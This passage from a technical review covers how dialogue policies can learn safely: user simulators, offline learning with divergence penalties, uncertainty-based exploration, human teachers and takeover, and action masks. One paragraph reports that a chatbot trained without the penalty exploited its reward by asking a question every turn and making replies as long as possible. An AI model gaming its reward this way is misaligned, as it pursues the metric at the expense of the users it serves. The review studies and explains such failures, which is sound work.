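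The errors also vary with the task and the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the user, and the agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria 18 tasks, chosen so that three fell at each of six levels of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%.

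With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average over the same levels is 50% by construction, so the simulator looks nearly right overall, but it was off by an average of 15.1 percentage points at individual levels. People succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that simulated users always failed, and on only 39.0% of the tasks that simulated users completed 60% of the time. Chance may explain some of the gap on the hardest tasks, because the researchers selected them based on only five simulated runs each. If simulated users had a true success rate of 30% on a task, they would still fail all five runs about one time in six.

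The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. A policy that looks safe in simulation could therefore fail some customers far more often than others.

Both studies used simulators to test agents that were no longer learning. The mismatch would probably matter more during training, because a learning agent moves towards behaviour that its simulator rewards. The participants were also playing assigned roles, like the callers in Cambridge.

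### Learning from recorded conversations

Recordings of real conversations avoid some of these problems because they contain what real people said. The simplest way to use them is supervised pre-training, or imitation. In *Offline-to-Online Co-Evolutional User Simulator and Dialogue System*, Chi, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) used it for both sides of the conversation. They trained one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict what the system would say and another to predict what the user would say, using a public collection of conversations about travel and restaurants.

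During imitation, a model replies to a history that people wrote, but in use that history includes its own earlier replies, so one mistake can lead to another. Chi and colleagues therefore had the two models talk to each other and improved both by reinforcement learning. The system's success rate rose from 70.5% after imitation to 82.6%.

Two learners that train only on each other can drift into conversations no person would have. To limit this, the researchers discarded dialogues with long runs of meaningless repetition and added a penalty for words to which the model itself assigned a low probability. Their 82.6% success rate is still for conversations with a simulated user. Even a policy that starts well after pre-training on rules can get worse when it begins to learn from live users.

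Offline learning goes further than imitation by using rewards to work out which recorded replies led to good results. However, Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the next actions, which tends to be too high when the estimates are uncertain. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. A live learner would try that action, get less reward than expected and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it, so the error stays and spreads to the states that lead there.

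Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, dealt with this by penalising a policy for moving away from a model of past conversations. Their policy chose one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000, and it maximised

$$L(q)=\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[r(\tau)]-D_{KL}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big]$$

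Here τ is a sequence of words, *r(τ)* is its reward, *q* is the new policy and *p* is the model of past conversations. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log *q(τ)* − log *p(τ)* over the sequences that the new policy produces. It is zero when *q* and *p* agree and grows when *q* favours words that are unlikely under *p*. The larger the constant *c*, the less the reward counts relative to the divergence.

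Suppose the new policy gives a word a probability of 0.5. If the older model gives it 0.25, the penalty for choosing the word is log 2, or about 0.7. If the older model gives it 0.001, the penalty is log 500, or about 6.2. With *c* = 1, the rarer word needs about 5.5 more reward to offset its larger penalty.

They also made the value estimates pessimistic by running the value network several times, with different parts switched off at random, and using the lowest result. The results vary widely for actions that rarely appear in the recordings, so those actions get low values.

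The researchers collected the training data, 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, by letting people chat with more than 40 models on a website. They computed the rewards afterwards from the text, giving credit for cheerful responses, long conversations, laughter and similar signs that a user was enjoying the chat. They then put the trained chatbots online, where 90 paid participants gave 718 sets of ratings. Each set covered quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35.

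Chatbots trained with the divergence penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, against 11.9 for ordinary offline Q-learning. Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited the reward by asking a question on every turn and making every reply as long as the software allowed, with sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it used plausible language and became more polite and cheerful.

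That is good evidence that the penalty prevents one kind of failure, but weaker evidence that offline learning improved the product. Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that their chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the older model did but got no better ratings for quality. The ratings also did not cover harmful advice. A model that stays close to past conversations is only as safe as those conversations, and some of this project's models had learned from Reddit, where dangerous medical advice can be phrased in ordinary language.

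Offline learning also needs recordings of varied behaviour. In this project, the variety came from people's conversations with dozens of earlier chatbots, many of which were presumably poor.

### Choosing what to try by uncertainty

An offline learner's caution hinders it after release, because the policy has to explore to improve. The 2011 Cambridge trial used a rule that considers both how good an action seems and how much evidence there is about it, instead of epsilon-greedy choice.

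The rule relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each action in each state an estimated value and a spread around the estimate. The spread is wide where the learner has little relevant experience and narrows as evidence comes in. On each turn, the system draws one value at random for every action from that action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw:

$$\tilde{Q}_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\bar{Q}(s,a_i),\,\sigma^2(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a=\arg\max_{a_i}\tilde{Q}_i$$

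Here $\bar{Q}$ is the estimate and σ is the spread, as a standard deviation. The method is a form of Thompson sampling and, unlike epsilon-greedy choice, has no exploration rate for the developer to set.

Suppose a state has three actions. A has an estimated value of 10 and a spread of 1, B has 8 and 3, and C has 2 and 1. B minus A has a mean of −2 and a spread of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16, so B beats A in about 26% of draws. The system tries B fairly often, which makes sense because B could well be better. C minus A has a mean of −8 and a spread of only 1.41, so C beats A in about 8 draws in a billion. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 would keep choosing C at random on one turn in thirty.

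Now suppose that nobody has tried C, so its spread is 8. The difference between C and A then has a spread of about 8.06, and C beats A in about 16% of draws, roughly five times as often as epsilon-greedy would pick C. Over ten visits to this state, C would beat A at least once with a probability of about 83%, while the epsilon-greedy learner would have a 29% chance of trying C at random.

The rule is therefore very good at avoiding known mistakes, but it is also fairly likely to make new ones. If C is dangerous and the first attempt brings a reward of −20, the estimate for C drops to about −17 and its spread to 2.8, assuming that single results vary with a standard deviation of 3. The system will then practically never choose C again, but a user has already received the dangerous action.

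Even this works only if the reward reflects the harm. Suppose C is the bank system reading out balances too early, and a satisfied caller's rating is worth 15. By the same calculation, the estimate for C rises to about 13, and C beats A in 87% of draws.

A Gaussian process can use a result in one state as evidence about similar states, and a function called a kernel sets how far that result applies. When Gašić and colleagues compared exploration rules on a simulator, however, their kernel treated each action as unrelated to the rest. With that setting, the system would learn nothing about "cancel the booking" from a disastrous "charge the card", and each dangerous action would have to harm at least one user before the system learned to avoid it.

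In that comparison, they ran 1,000 training sessions and tested the policies on 1,000 simulated conversations after every 200 training conversations. Rewards varied less from session to session with the sampling rule than with epsilon-greedy, and they took this as a sign of a lower risk of bad actions during learning. The comparison probably understates the advantage over plain random exploration, for two reasons. The epsilon-greedy learner was a refined version that used the spread of the estimates to choose its exploratory actions. They also switched off its exploration during the tests, so the results exclude the bad attempts it would have made on users. They also assumed perfect understanding of the user and perfectly accurate rewards, neither of which the live system had.

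Gaussian processes become slow and need a lot of memory when states are large and training is long. The film-booking system in *BBQ-Networks* described each state with 268 numbers, and its developers couldn't get a Gaussian process to work well on it. They instead used a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a distribution for every weight rather than a single number. The system draws one set of weights and takes the action with the highest predicted value under those weights. After training in simulation, the best version succeeded in 50% of conversations, compared with 27% for epsilon-greedy. It also did significantly better in tests with people. Those tests used policies that had finished learning, so they don't show how many bad attempts the method would make while learning from live users.

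The same experiments show why careful exploration cannot replace training before release. A new Bayesian network has no evidence, so at first it explores uniformly at random. Neither it nor the standard learner succeeded even once until the developers added conversations from a crude rule-based system to its memory. That system succeeded only 18% of the time, but 100 of its conversations were enough to give the learner examples of success.

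### Cutting failures short and handing over hard requests

When an attempt goes wrong, the system can at least stop wasting the caller's time. Zhao and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which every continuation fails. In practice, they detect one by counting the database entries that match the user's request. If the count drops to zero while the conversation is still going, the system treats its last action as the cause.

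When a conversation reaches a dead end, the method goes back to the state before the action that led there. One version then asks for whichever detail would narrow down the database most, such as the date of a film. The other blocks the action and lets the policy choose again. Both store the failure with an extra penalty, so that the policy learns to avoid it. In simulated film bookings, dead ends accounted for 64% of the standard learner's failed conversations, compared with 3% for the first version and 23% for the second. The first version lost much of its advantage when the researchers added errors in understanding, which any telephone service will have.

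Going back to an earlier dialogue state spares callers a long and pointless conversation, but it does not undo purchases or other actions the system has already taken. In Zhao and colleagues' example of the method succeeding, the system has already confirmed the purchase of two tickets for the wrong day, and it asks for the date only after the user objects.

A developer can avoid more of these failures by deciding in advance which conversations the policy should handle at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, gave a film-booking system a fixed budget for conversations with real users. Before each one, the policy practised the user's goal on a learned model of user behaviour. The result decided what happened next:

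- If the policy succeeded in at least two-thirds of the practice conversations, it kept training on simulated ones and no real user took part.
- If it succeeded in a third or fewer, a human agent served the real user, and the policy learned from the recording.
- In between, the policy talked to the real user itself.

A conversation with a human agent used two units of the budget because it involved two people, while a conversation with the policy used one. If only one unit was left for that stage of training, the policy had to take the next request, even if it handled that kind of request badly.

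With a total budget of 200 units and real users throughout, the system reached a success rate of 75% after 100 rounds of training. A standard deep Q-network reached 30%, and a learner with the same kind of user model but no human agents reached 42%. After 200 rounds, the three success rates were 76%, 54% and 67%, respectively. The system's main benefit therefore came early in training, when a new policy does the most damage. Human agents served the users whose requests the policy handled worst.

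The result comes from only two training runs per system. The researchers also assigned the users' goals, and they more often chose goals that the policy had failed at or rarely encountered. In simulation, this selection contributed more to the improvement than the timing of the budget did. Customers of a public service bring their own requests, so the operator could not select goals this way and would have to recognise a difficult request after the conversation had begun.

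## Human supervision while the policy is learned

In Zhang and colleagues' film-booking experiment, a human agent served the customer throughout the conversation. A person can also monitor the policy's conversation and step in for a single turn, which takes less staff time and corrects the policy where it goes wrong. *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a scheme for task-oriented systems, calling the person the teacher.

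### A turn with a teacher present

In companion teaching, the state tracker sends the dialogue state to the policy and the teacher at the same time. For the caller who wants somewhere cheap in the north, both receive a probability of 0.55 for north and 0.90 for cheap. The turn then goes like this:

1. The policy picks an action. A badly trained one might pick "repeat", although the caller was fairly clear.
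2. The teacher decides whether to step in.
3. A teacher who steps in can supply an example action, such as "confirm area", which the system sends to the caller in place of the policy's own choice. Or the teacher can let "repeat" go out and give critic advice, an extra reward or penalty for that turn.
4. The caller replies, and the learner updates its estimates using the normal reward plus any critic advice.

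Chen and colleagues think call-centre staff could work this way because they already do something similar. The staff consult database results that reflect the system's interpretation of the request, and often pick a reply from several that the software recommends.

With critic advice, the teacher can only judge an action the system has already taken. Suppose a learner keeps its values in a table and rates "charge the card" at 10.0 in some state, with the correct action at 9.5. Each charge earns the 10.0 the learner first expected, minus a 1-point penalty from the teacher. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to 9.9, then 9.81, and drops below 9.5 only after the seventh penalty, when the system has already charged seven callers. A bigger penalty would shorten the sequence, but the system would still charge the first caller.

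An example action protects the first caller too, if the teacher steps in on that turn. The learner stores the teacher's action and the reward that followed as if it had chosen the action itself while exploring, so it can learn that some of the teacher's choices work badly.

However, if the teacher replaces "charge the card" with "confirm area", the table gets a better value for confirming the area, but its value for charging the card stays at 10.0. The system may then charge the card as soon as the teacher leaves. Supplying actions also takes more of the teacher's time than judging them.

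Critic advice can work faster if the learner treats it as a label on the action instead of as part of the reward. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, in *Interactive reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue management*, had a simulated judge mark individual actions as right or wrong. If *n* is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones for action *a* in state *s*, and *C* is the assumed probability that a label is correct, the probability that the action is the best one, judging by the labels alone, is

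$$P_F(a\mid s)=\frac{C^{\,n}}{C^{\,n}+(1-C)^{\,n}}$$

The system multiplies this by the policy's own probability for the action and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives two actions a 50% chance each, and *C* is 0.95. One negative label on the first action lowers its *P_F* to 0.05, while the unlabelled action stays at 0.5, so the first action's chance falls from 50% to about 9%. A second negative label lowers it to about 0.5%. With a less reliable judge, at *C* = 0.75, the first label would only lower it to 33%.

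In a simulated restaurant search, this method learned to answer a new kind of question much faster than a learner that turned each label into a reward of plus or minus 0.5. Shah and colleagues estimate that it still needed two to five times as many conversations as a system that learns from an expert's recorded conversations. But ordinary users or untrained judges can provide the labels, which is cheaper than training people to act as experts.

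### Predicting the teacher's choices

Chen and colleagues used example actions while the teacher was present and automatic critic advice afterwards, a method they call example action with predicted critique.

While the teacher is supplying actions, each one goes to the caller and earns a fixed bonus δ. The software also saves the dialogue states together with the teacher's actions. Once it has enough of them, it trains a second model to predict which action the teacher would choose in a given state, with a probability *p*. When the teacher is away, the policy acts by itself, and the software compares its choice with the prediction. The extra reward for the turn is

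$$c_t=\begin{cases}+\delta p & \text{if the policy chose the predicted action}\\ -\delta p & \text{if it chose another}\end{cases}$$

In the experiment, δ was 1, each turn lost 1 point, and a successful conversation earned 30. If the predictor gives "confirm area" a probability of 0.8, the reward for the turn is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 if the policy picks that action and −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 if it picks "repeat". An uncertain prediction has less effect, which is sensible for a model trained on a few hundred conversations.

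The predicted critique still comes after the action. It helps the policy improve sooner, but on any turn without the teacher, the caller gets whatever action the policy chose.

This scheme also discourages good departures from the teacher's habits. With *p* = 0.8, choosing a different action earns 1.6 points less than agreeing. Since a success earns 30 points, the different action has to raise the chance of success by more than 5.3 percentage points to be worth choosing, assuming the conversation length stays the same. The learner could therefore miss small improvements while the predictor is on.

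The trial used the Cambridge restaurant domain, an agenda-based user simulator, and a trained policy with a 78% success rate as the teacher. The teacher had a budget of 1,500 turns and used it all at the start. With the combined method, the success rate over the previous 1,000 conversations stayed above 70% throughout training. In separate tests after 500 conversations, the policy's success rate was nearly 70%, about 10% higher than with example actions alone. These are averages of only three training runs.

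### When to ask for help

Using the whole budget at the start is simple, but it wastes the teacher's time on turns that the policy would have handled correctly. If the teacher decides when to step in, someone has to watch every conversation. Chang and colleagues therefore let the learner request help and compared several rules for when to ask.

Two of the rules use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state:

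$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

One rule triggers a request for help in important states, where the gap is more than 5 and the choice of action therefore matters a great deal. Another does so in uncertain states, where the gap is less than 10, because a narrow gap means that the learner can't tell good actions from bad ones. With these settings, a state with a gap between 5 and 10 counts as both important and uncertain.

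The gap between action values is unreliable early in training, because a new network may give every action much the same value. That would explain why the important-state rule used its budget slowly at first, when callers needed the most protection.

The next rule predicts failure. Chang and colleagues split the value function into two parts, one for the future turn penalties and one for the success bonus, and trained a single network to estimate both. The learner requests help when the success part, for the action it has chosen, is low compared with its recent average:

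$$T(s_t)<\alpha\,\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w}^{t-1}T(s_j)$$

Here *T* is the predicted success bonus, the average covers the previous *w* = 25 turns, and α = 1.2. In the conversation where the half-trained policy kept asking the user to repeat themselves, this rule flagged a problem on the third turn, early enough for a teacher to step in.

The published value of α is odd. If the recent average is 20, the learner requests help whenever it predicts less than 24, which includes turns that look slightly better than usual. That should use up the budget quickly, yet Chang and colleagues report that part of the budget was left over when the teacher supplied example actions under this rule.

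Failure prediction can catch some exploratory actions that the uncertain-state rule misses. An epsilon-greedy learner can randomly choose a harmful action in a state where it clearly prefers another, and the uncertain-state rule would not call the teacher. A rule that evaluates the chosen action could call the teacher if the learner already rates that action badly.

The remaining rules were to request help on 60% of turns at random, to use the whole budget early, and to request help only when there was both uncertainty and predicted failure. Pairing each of the six timing rules with each of critic advice, example actions and the combined method gave 18 schemes. Each scheme had at most 1,000 teaching turns. The Risk Index was the total shortfall of the success rate below a 65% threshold during training.

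| When the teacher helps | Risk Index, critic advice | Risk Index, example actions | Risk Index, combined method | Conversations to reach 70% success, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98.5 | 110.6 | 56.1 | 4,354.7 |
| At random | 193.4 | 102.4 | 65.5 | 2,979.2 |
| In important states | 230.8 | 121.7 | 66.0 | 3,768.7 |
| In uncertain states | 183.5 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 3,300.2 |
| When it predicts failure | 154.4 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 2,798.4 |
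| When uncertain and predicting failure | 131.6 | 101.8 | 54.6 | 2,702.2 |
| Never | 202.9 | 202.9 | 202.9 | 3,204.1 |

The combined method had the lowest risk under every timing rule. Its lowest risk index was 44.5, when the teacher helped in uncertain states, which is 78% below the index without a teacher. That is about 158 fewer failed conversations below the threshold, or roughly one fewer for every six teaching turns.

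The worst scheme, critic advice in important states, raised the index to 230.8. Chang and colleagues suggest that even correct advice can confuse the learner if it is badly timed. Critic advice did best when the teacher gave it early, which is consistent with the fact that a penalty only helps later callers.

Lower risk often came with slower learning. Seventeen of the schemes reduced the index, but ten of those took longer to reach a 70% success rate than the learner with no teacher. The clearest case is the combined method with early help, which had an index of 56.1 but needed 4,354.7 conversations to reach that rate, compared with 3,204.1 without teaching. An operator would probably accept the delay, since the extra conversations happen at a tolerable success rate.

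Small differences in the last column mean little. Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the test results,

$$f(t)=a-b\,e^{-(t/c)^2}$$

and calculated when the curve reaches 70%. In this formula *a* is the level at which success stops rising, *b* is the distance from the starting level to *a*, and *c* sets the speed. With *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 2,000, a final level of 75% gives about 2,540 conversations, and a final level of 72% gives about 3,180. A three-point change in where the curve flattens out therefore shifts the answer by some 640 conversations, more than the difference between several of the schemes.

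Teaching mattered more when only 30% of simulated users gave feedback. The best scheme then had an index of 155.4, compared with 608.2 without a teacher. It was slow, taking 8,420.9 conversations to reach the target, but even after 10,000 conversations it was impossible to predict when the learner without a teacher would reach it.

A budget of 1,000 turns covers very few customers, though. In the earlier example, an eight-turn conversation had a 4.9% chance of containing a harmful random action. A teacher who replaced a randomly chosen 60% of the actions would reduce that chance to about 2%, but would use up the budget after some 210 conversations. The risk would then return to 4.9% unless the learner had stopped exploring at random.

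### A set of rules as the teacher

Hand-written rules can replace the human teacher at almost no cost, and the system can consult them on every turn. Chen and colleagues' *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN*, from the same Shanghai group, used the three restaurant rules this way. The rules succeed in only 69.5% of conversations, so the learner must eventually stop following them to do much better.

The method decides when to stop by measuring the learner's certainty. On each turn, the system runs the network 32 times with dropout, which Jaques and colleagues also used, randomly switching off 20% of the units in each hidden layer. Each run counts as one vote for its highest-valued action, and the learner's choice is the action with the most votes. If "offer 2" gets 20 votes, "confirm area" 8 and "request food" 4, the learner chooses "offer 2" with a certainty of 20/32, or 62.5%.

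The software averages this certainty over each conversation and then over a window of recent conversations. While the average is well below a set threshold, the rules often supply the action. They do so less often as the average approaches the threshold. Removing the rules all at once would cause a drop in quality that users would notice.

The rules also provide critic advice on every turn, adding 0.05 to the reward when the learner agrees with them and subtracting 0.05 when it disagrees. Each turn already carries a penalty of 0.05, so agreement cancels the penalty and disagreement doubles it. The learner keeps its own experiences and the teacher's in separate memories, and it trains on the teacher's less often as its confidence grows.

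Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, because all 32 runs can make the same mistake. All help ends permanently once average certainty has stayed above the threshold for a full window of conversations. If callers later begin making a new kind of request, help from the rules won't resume, however uncertain the learner becomes. An operator could fix this by letting the help resume when certainty falls.

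The safety loss, which measures the shortfall below the rules' own success rate, fell a long way over 10,000 simulated conversations:

| Method | Teacher | Safety loss | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | None | 1,043.3 | 68.4% |
| Dropout network with 32 votes | None | 258.0 | 74.9% |
| Actor-critic learner | None | 1,020.8 | 72.7% |
| Actor-critic learner, pre-trained | Rules, 500 recorded conversations | 176.9 | 72.6% |
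| Example actions at the start | Rules, 500 conversations | 48.8 | 75.1% |
| Gradual withdrawal, one shared memory | Rules | 30.6 | 74.9% |
| Full method | Rules | 18.6 | 75.1% |

About three-quarters of the fall from 1,043.3 to 18.6 came from the voting network, before any teacher was involved. The pre-training result also comes from a different kind of learner, an actor-critic, which trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. The fair comparison is therefore with the 1,020.8 that the same learner scored without pre-training. The pre-trained learner's success rate dipped sharply when it began to learn from users, possibly because it first had to unlearn habits picked up from imitating mediocre rules.

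With the full method, the loss is one extra failure in about 540 conversations. Running the rules alone would have caused no loss. In return for the 18.6 extra failures, the operator gets a policy that succeeds 5.6 percentage points more often, which prevents about 560 failures in the next 10,000 conversations.

The learner's disagreements with its teacher were useful in themselves. Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated conversations with the rules choosing each action, and recorded what a trained policy would have done on each turn. In more than half of the turns where the rules offered a restaurant based on a single constraint, the policy would have chosen another action. This comparison led to the rule about asking for the area first, which raised the success rate from 69.5% to 74.9%.

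The policy also tended to make an offer where the rules would have confirmed the area, price or name. Revising the confirmation rule accordingly had a smaller effect by itself, raising success to 70.5%, but it shortened conversations slightly.

A commercial service could copy this arrangement without exposing callers to the learner's choices. The rules would handle the calls while the policy ran in the background, and an expert would review where the two disagreed before changing anything. The policy would still have to learn elsewhere first, and comparing its choices with those of the rules would not show how callers would have responded to them.

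Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues (2020), in *Diluted Near-Optimal Expert Demonstrations for Guiding Dialogue Stochastic Policy Optimisation*, also used hand-written rules as the expert, but gave them a fixed share of the turns. In one version the expert supplied half of the actions throughout training. They report better early performance in simulation. With this split, the learner would still have a 97% chance of choosing at least one action in a five-turn conversation, so the method's main benefit is faster learning rather than protection for individual callers.

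### From simulated teachers to paid ones

The results of the three Shanghai papers all come from simulated users and teachers in one restaurant domain. Unlike a human, a simulated teacher replies instantly, doesn't tire and applies the same policy on every turn. Chen and colleagues wrote that they hoped to repeat the work with human teachers, as did Chang and colleagues.

Facebook researchers had already tried human feedback on a simpler task, answering questions about films. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) first trained a program on 1,000 questions with known answers. They then let it answer another 10,000 while paid workers on Mechanical Turk wrote comments such as "that's a movie genre and not the name of the writer". The program learned by predicting these comments, by imitating the answers that earned a reward, or both.

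Without numerical rewards for the new questions, the program trained by imitation could learn only from the original 1,000 and reached 33.3% accuracy. Adding the workers' written comments raised this to 43.1%, so the feedback was useful even though workers gave it in their own words. But they saw the correct answers beforehand, they commented only after the program had replied, and no customer depended on the result.

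In Li and colleagues' simulations, learning from comments alone made accuracy unstable. On questions about short stories, accuracy reached 100% in the third round of training, fell to 30% in the fourth, returned to 100% and then fell to 29%. A model that makes no mistakes receives only praise, and after enough of it, the model predicts praise for every answer. Giving random answers half of the time prevented the collapse, but would be a very bad solution for a public service. Balancing the training data between positive and negative comments also worked, without requiring new mistakes.

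A trial at Airbnb came closer to companion teaching with real staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a support tool in which a language model drafts two replies to each customer message. A support agent compares them, decides whether to use one, rates the documents the model relied on and points out any missing information. Forty agents did this for more than 5,000 real cases in the United States, and the company retrained its models on their judgements.

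The human agent reads each draft before the customer does and can reject a bad one, and the rejection still becomes training data. In tests after retraining, 88.2% of replies were correct, up from 85.1%. Roughly one in eight was still wrong, which is a good reason to keep the agent. The time between model updates also fell from three months to weeks.

The drawback is that a person handles every case. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day alongside normal work and was about as productive as colleagues who did no annotation. They had time to annotate because customers wrote through a message service that allowed hours for a reply.

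For faster channels, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could annotate after the conversation instead. In about 2,000 cases, the delay made little difference to most judgements, but it made agents worse at recording what information had been missing. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of those notes when agents wrote them immediately and 63.9% when they wrote them later.

Real teachers are also less consistent than simulated ones. When reviewers compared the agents' annotations with the replies the agents had sent, the agreement score for whether an agent had adopted a suggestion was only 77.5%. A filter based on a language model discarded 34.5% of the examples before the company trained the model that writes replies. The simulated studies include no comparable inconsistency, so they probably overstate how much a learner gains from each teaching turn.

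### Taking over a live conversation

Most services can't afford to have a person approve every message, so they let the software talk to users and call someone when it has a problem. A large experiment at Alibaba measured how well this kind of supervision works. The AI agent in the experiment was already in service rather than learning a new policy, but the delays and missed warnings would have the same effect on a system that was still learning.

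In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers on the shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Of these, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while serving other customers themselves. The other 345 handled all requests without the agent. Monitoring software could pass a chat to the supervisor, who could also take over at any time.

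The researchers matched each of the 11,069 supervised AI chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

| Reason for takeover | Share of AI chats | Change in duration | Change in repeat contacts within a week | Change in rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request the AI couldn't handle | 44.1% | +19.1% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
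| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | Not significant | −0.86 |

Wang and colleagues estimated chat durations on a logarithmic scale, where large changes do not exactly match percentage changes. In percentage terms, chats with frustrated customers took about 50% longer, and chats without a takeover were about 48% shorter.

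People finished 65% of the AI's chats, although Alibaba had selected these as the standard ones. A policy that was still learning would presumably need help more often. The arrangement still saved time because the chats the AI finished itself were so short. The average duration of all chats, including those the workers handled without the AI, fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings.

Takeover worked well when the AI met a request that it couldn't handle. It worked badly with frustrated customers, apparently in large part because it came too late. The reported averages suggest that these customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI before a person took over, compared with about three when the AI couldn't handle the request. After taking over from the AI with frustrated customers, workers sent fewer messages and took less initiative in finding a solution. Wang and colleagues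 think the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation and so made less effort.

Some of that gap in ratings may come from how the chats were selected. Chats entered the frustrated group because the customer was unhappy, whereas the matched chats had similar customers and topics but weren't selected for unhappiness. The experiment also didn't randomize when workers stepped in, so it can't prove that an earlier takeover would have saved the same chats.

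The chats without a takeover are more worrying for supervision, because their ratings were 0.86 points lower than those of matched human chats and neither the software nor the supervisor intervened. These customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's manner. Even so, a supervisor with about three chats open at once evidently misses much dissatisfaction. A policy that disclosed bank balances too early would be even harder to catch, because the customer would seem pleased.

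Delay is another problem for companion teaching. After a takeover, workers took around 20 seconds on average to answer each message. That is tolerable in a text chat, but a telephone caller would hear silence for that long while a teacher read the state and chose an action. A system could play a holding message or fall back on a safe rule, but it would then need to avoid asking the teacher too often.

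Designers disagree somewhat on what should trigger a takeover. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that the system hand over before a frustrated user has to ask repeatedly, and that it give the person taking over a summary of the conversation, the user's details and everything the AI has tried. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a more cautious customer-service system. It counts clarifications and requests for a person over several turns, and fixed rules then decide whether to hand over. This should prevent a transfer over one misunderstood word, but it could also keep an angry customer waiting for another turn or two, which is harmful if the Alibaba pattern holds elsewhere.

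Both takeover and teaching let another person see the conversation. Taobao's supervisors were independent remote workers using phones or computers, and their logged activity included viewing customers' order histories. A teacher in the restaurant service could work with much less information, since "north, 0.55" and "cheap, 0.90" reveal very little about the caller. But a teacher who sees only the state can't tell when the speech recogniser has misheard the caller, and will correct the policy based on the wrong request. A bank's software could hide the balance but show whether the caller had passed the identity check, which would be enough for a supervisor to stop the policy from reading out the balance too soon.

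## Prohibited and permitted action lists

An action mask is a computation that removes prohibited actions from a dialogue policy's options. For example, a bank's software already records whether a caller has passed the identity check, so it can test that condition on every turn and remove "read out the balance" from the options until the caller has passed. The mask protects callers from the first call onward and needs no staff during the call.

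### How an action mask works

Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, describe a mask for a dialogue system that can also perform operations such as placing a phone call. Suppose a caller has asked for a colleague by name, and the system has not yet found the colleague's number. The turn goes like this:

1. The developer's code updates the state, which shows a name but no number.
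2. If-then rules give each action a 1 if the state allows it and a 0 if it doesn't. "Place the call" gets a 0.
3. The policy gives every action a probability, including the excluded ones.
4. The software multiplies each probability by the action's 1 or 0 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. The system takes the most probable action or, while it is learning, draws one at random according to the new probabilities.

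If π is the policy's own probability and *m* is the 1 or 0 from the rules, the new probability of action *a* in state *s* is

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(a,s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(b,s)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

If the policy gives four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rules exclude the last one, the other three add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 gives 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222.

A policy that works with Q-values needs no rescaling. It takes the highest-valued action in the permitted set *A(s)*:

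$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}Q(s,a)$$

Masking matters most during exploration, so an epsilon-greedy learner must also make its random draws from the permitted set *A(s)*. If the developer applies the mask only when the system picks the highest-valued action, the system can still pick a prohibited action when it explores.

The rules must always leave at least one action. If they exclude everything, the sum in the formula is zero and the system has no action to take, so a sensible developer keeps one harmless action, such as transferring the call to a person, always available. Masking also doesn't ensure a good choice among the remaining actions. If the policy gave 97% of its probability to an excluded action and 2% and 1% to the other two, the mask raises those to 67% and 33%, and the system acts on a preference that was close to noise.

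### The learning update needs the same mask

With a mask in place, the Q-learning update must use the best next action that the rules allow. In the earlier restaurant example, that action was worth 0.75, which gave "offer 2" a target of 0.70 after the turn penalty. If the next state also has an excluded action with an estimate of 0.95 and the update ignores the mask, the target becomes 0.90. Like an offline learner, the system never tries the excluded action, so it can't correct an overestimate. The policy then steers callers towards a state that looks valuable only because of an action the system isn't allowed to take there.

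Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, have a similar problem. After a good conversation, they raise the score of each action the system took and lower the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities. If the system took the first of the four actions above, an update using the masked probabilities raises its score by 1 − 0.444 = 0.556 units, lowers the permitted alternatives by 0.333 and 0.222, and leaves the excluded action's score unchanged. The original probabilities would give changes of +0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, lowering the excluded action's score even though the system could not have chosen it.

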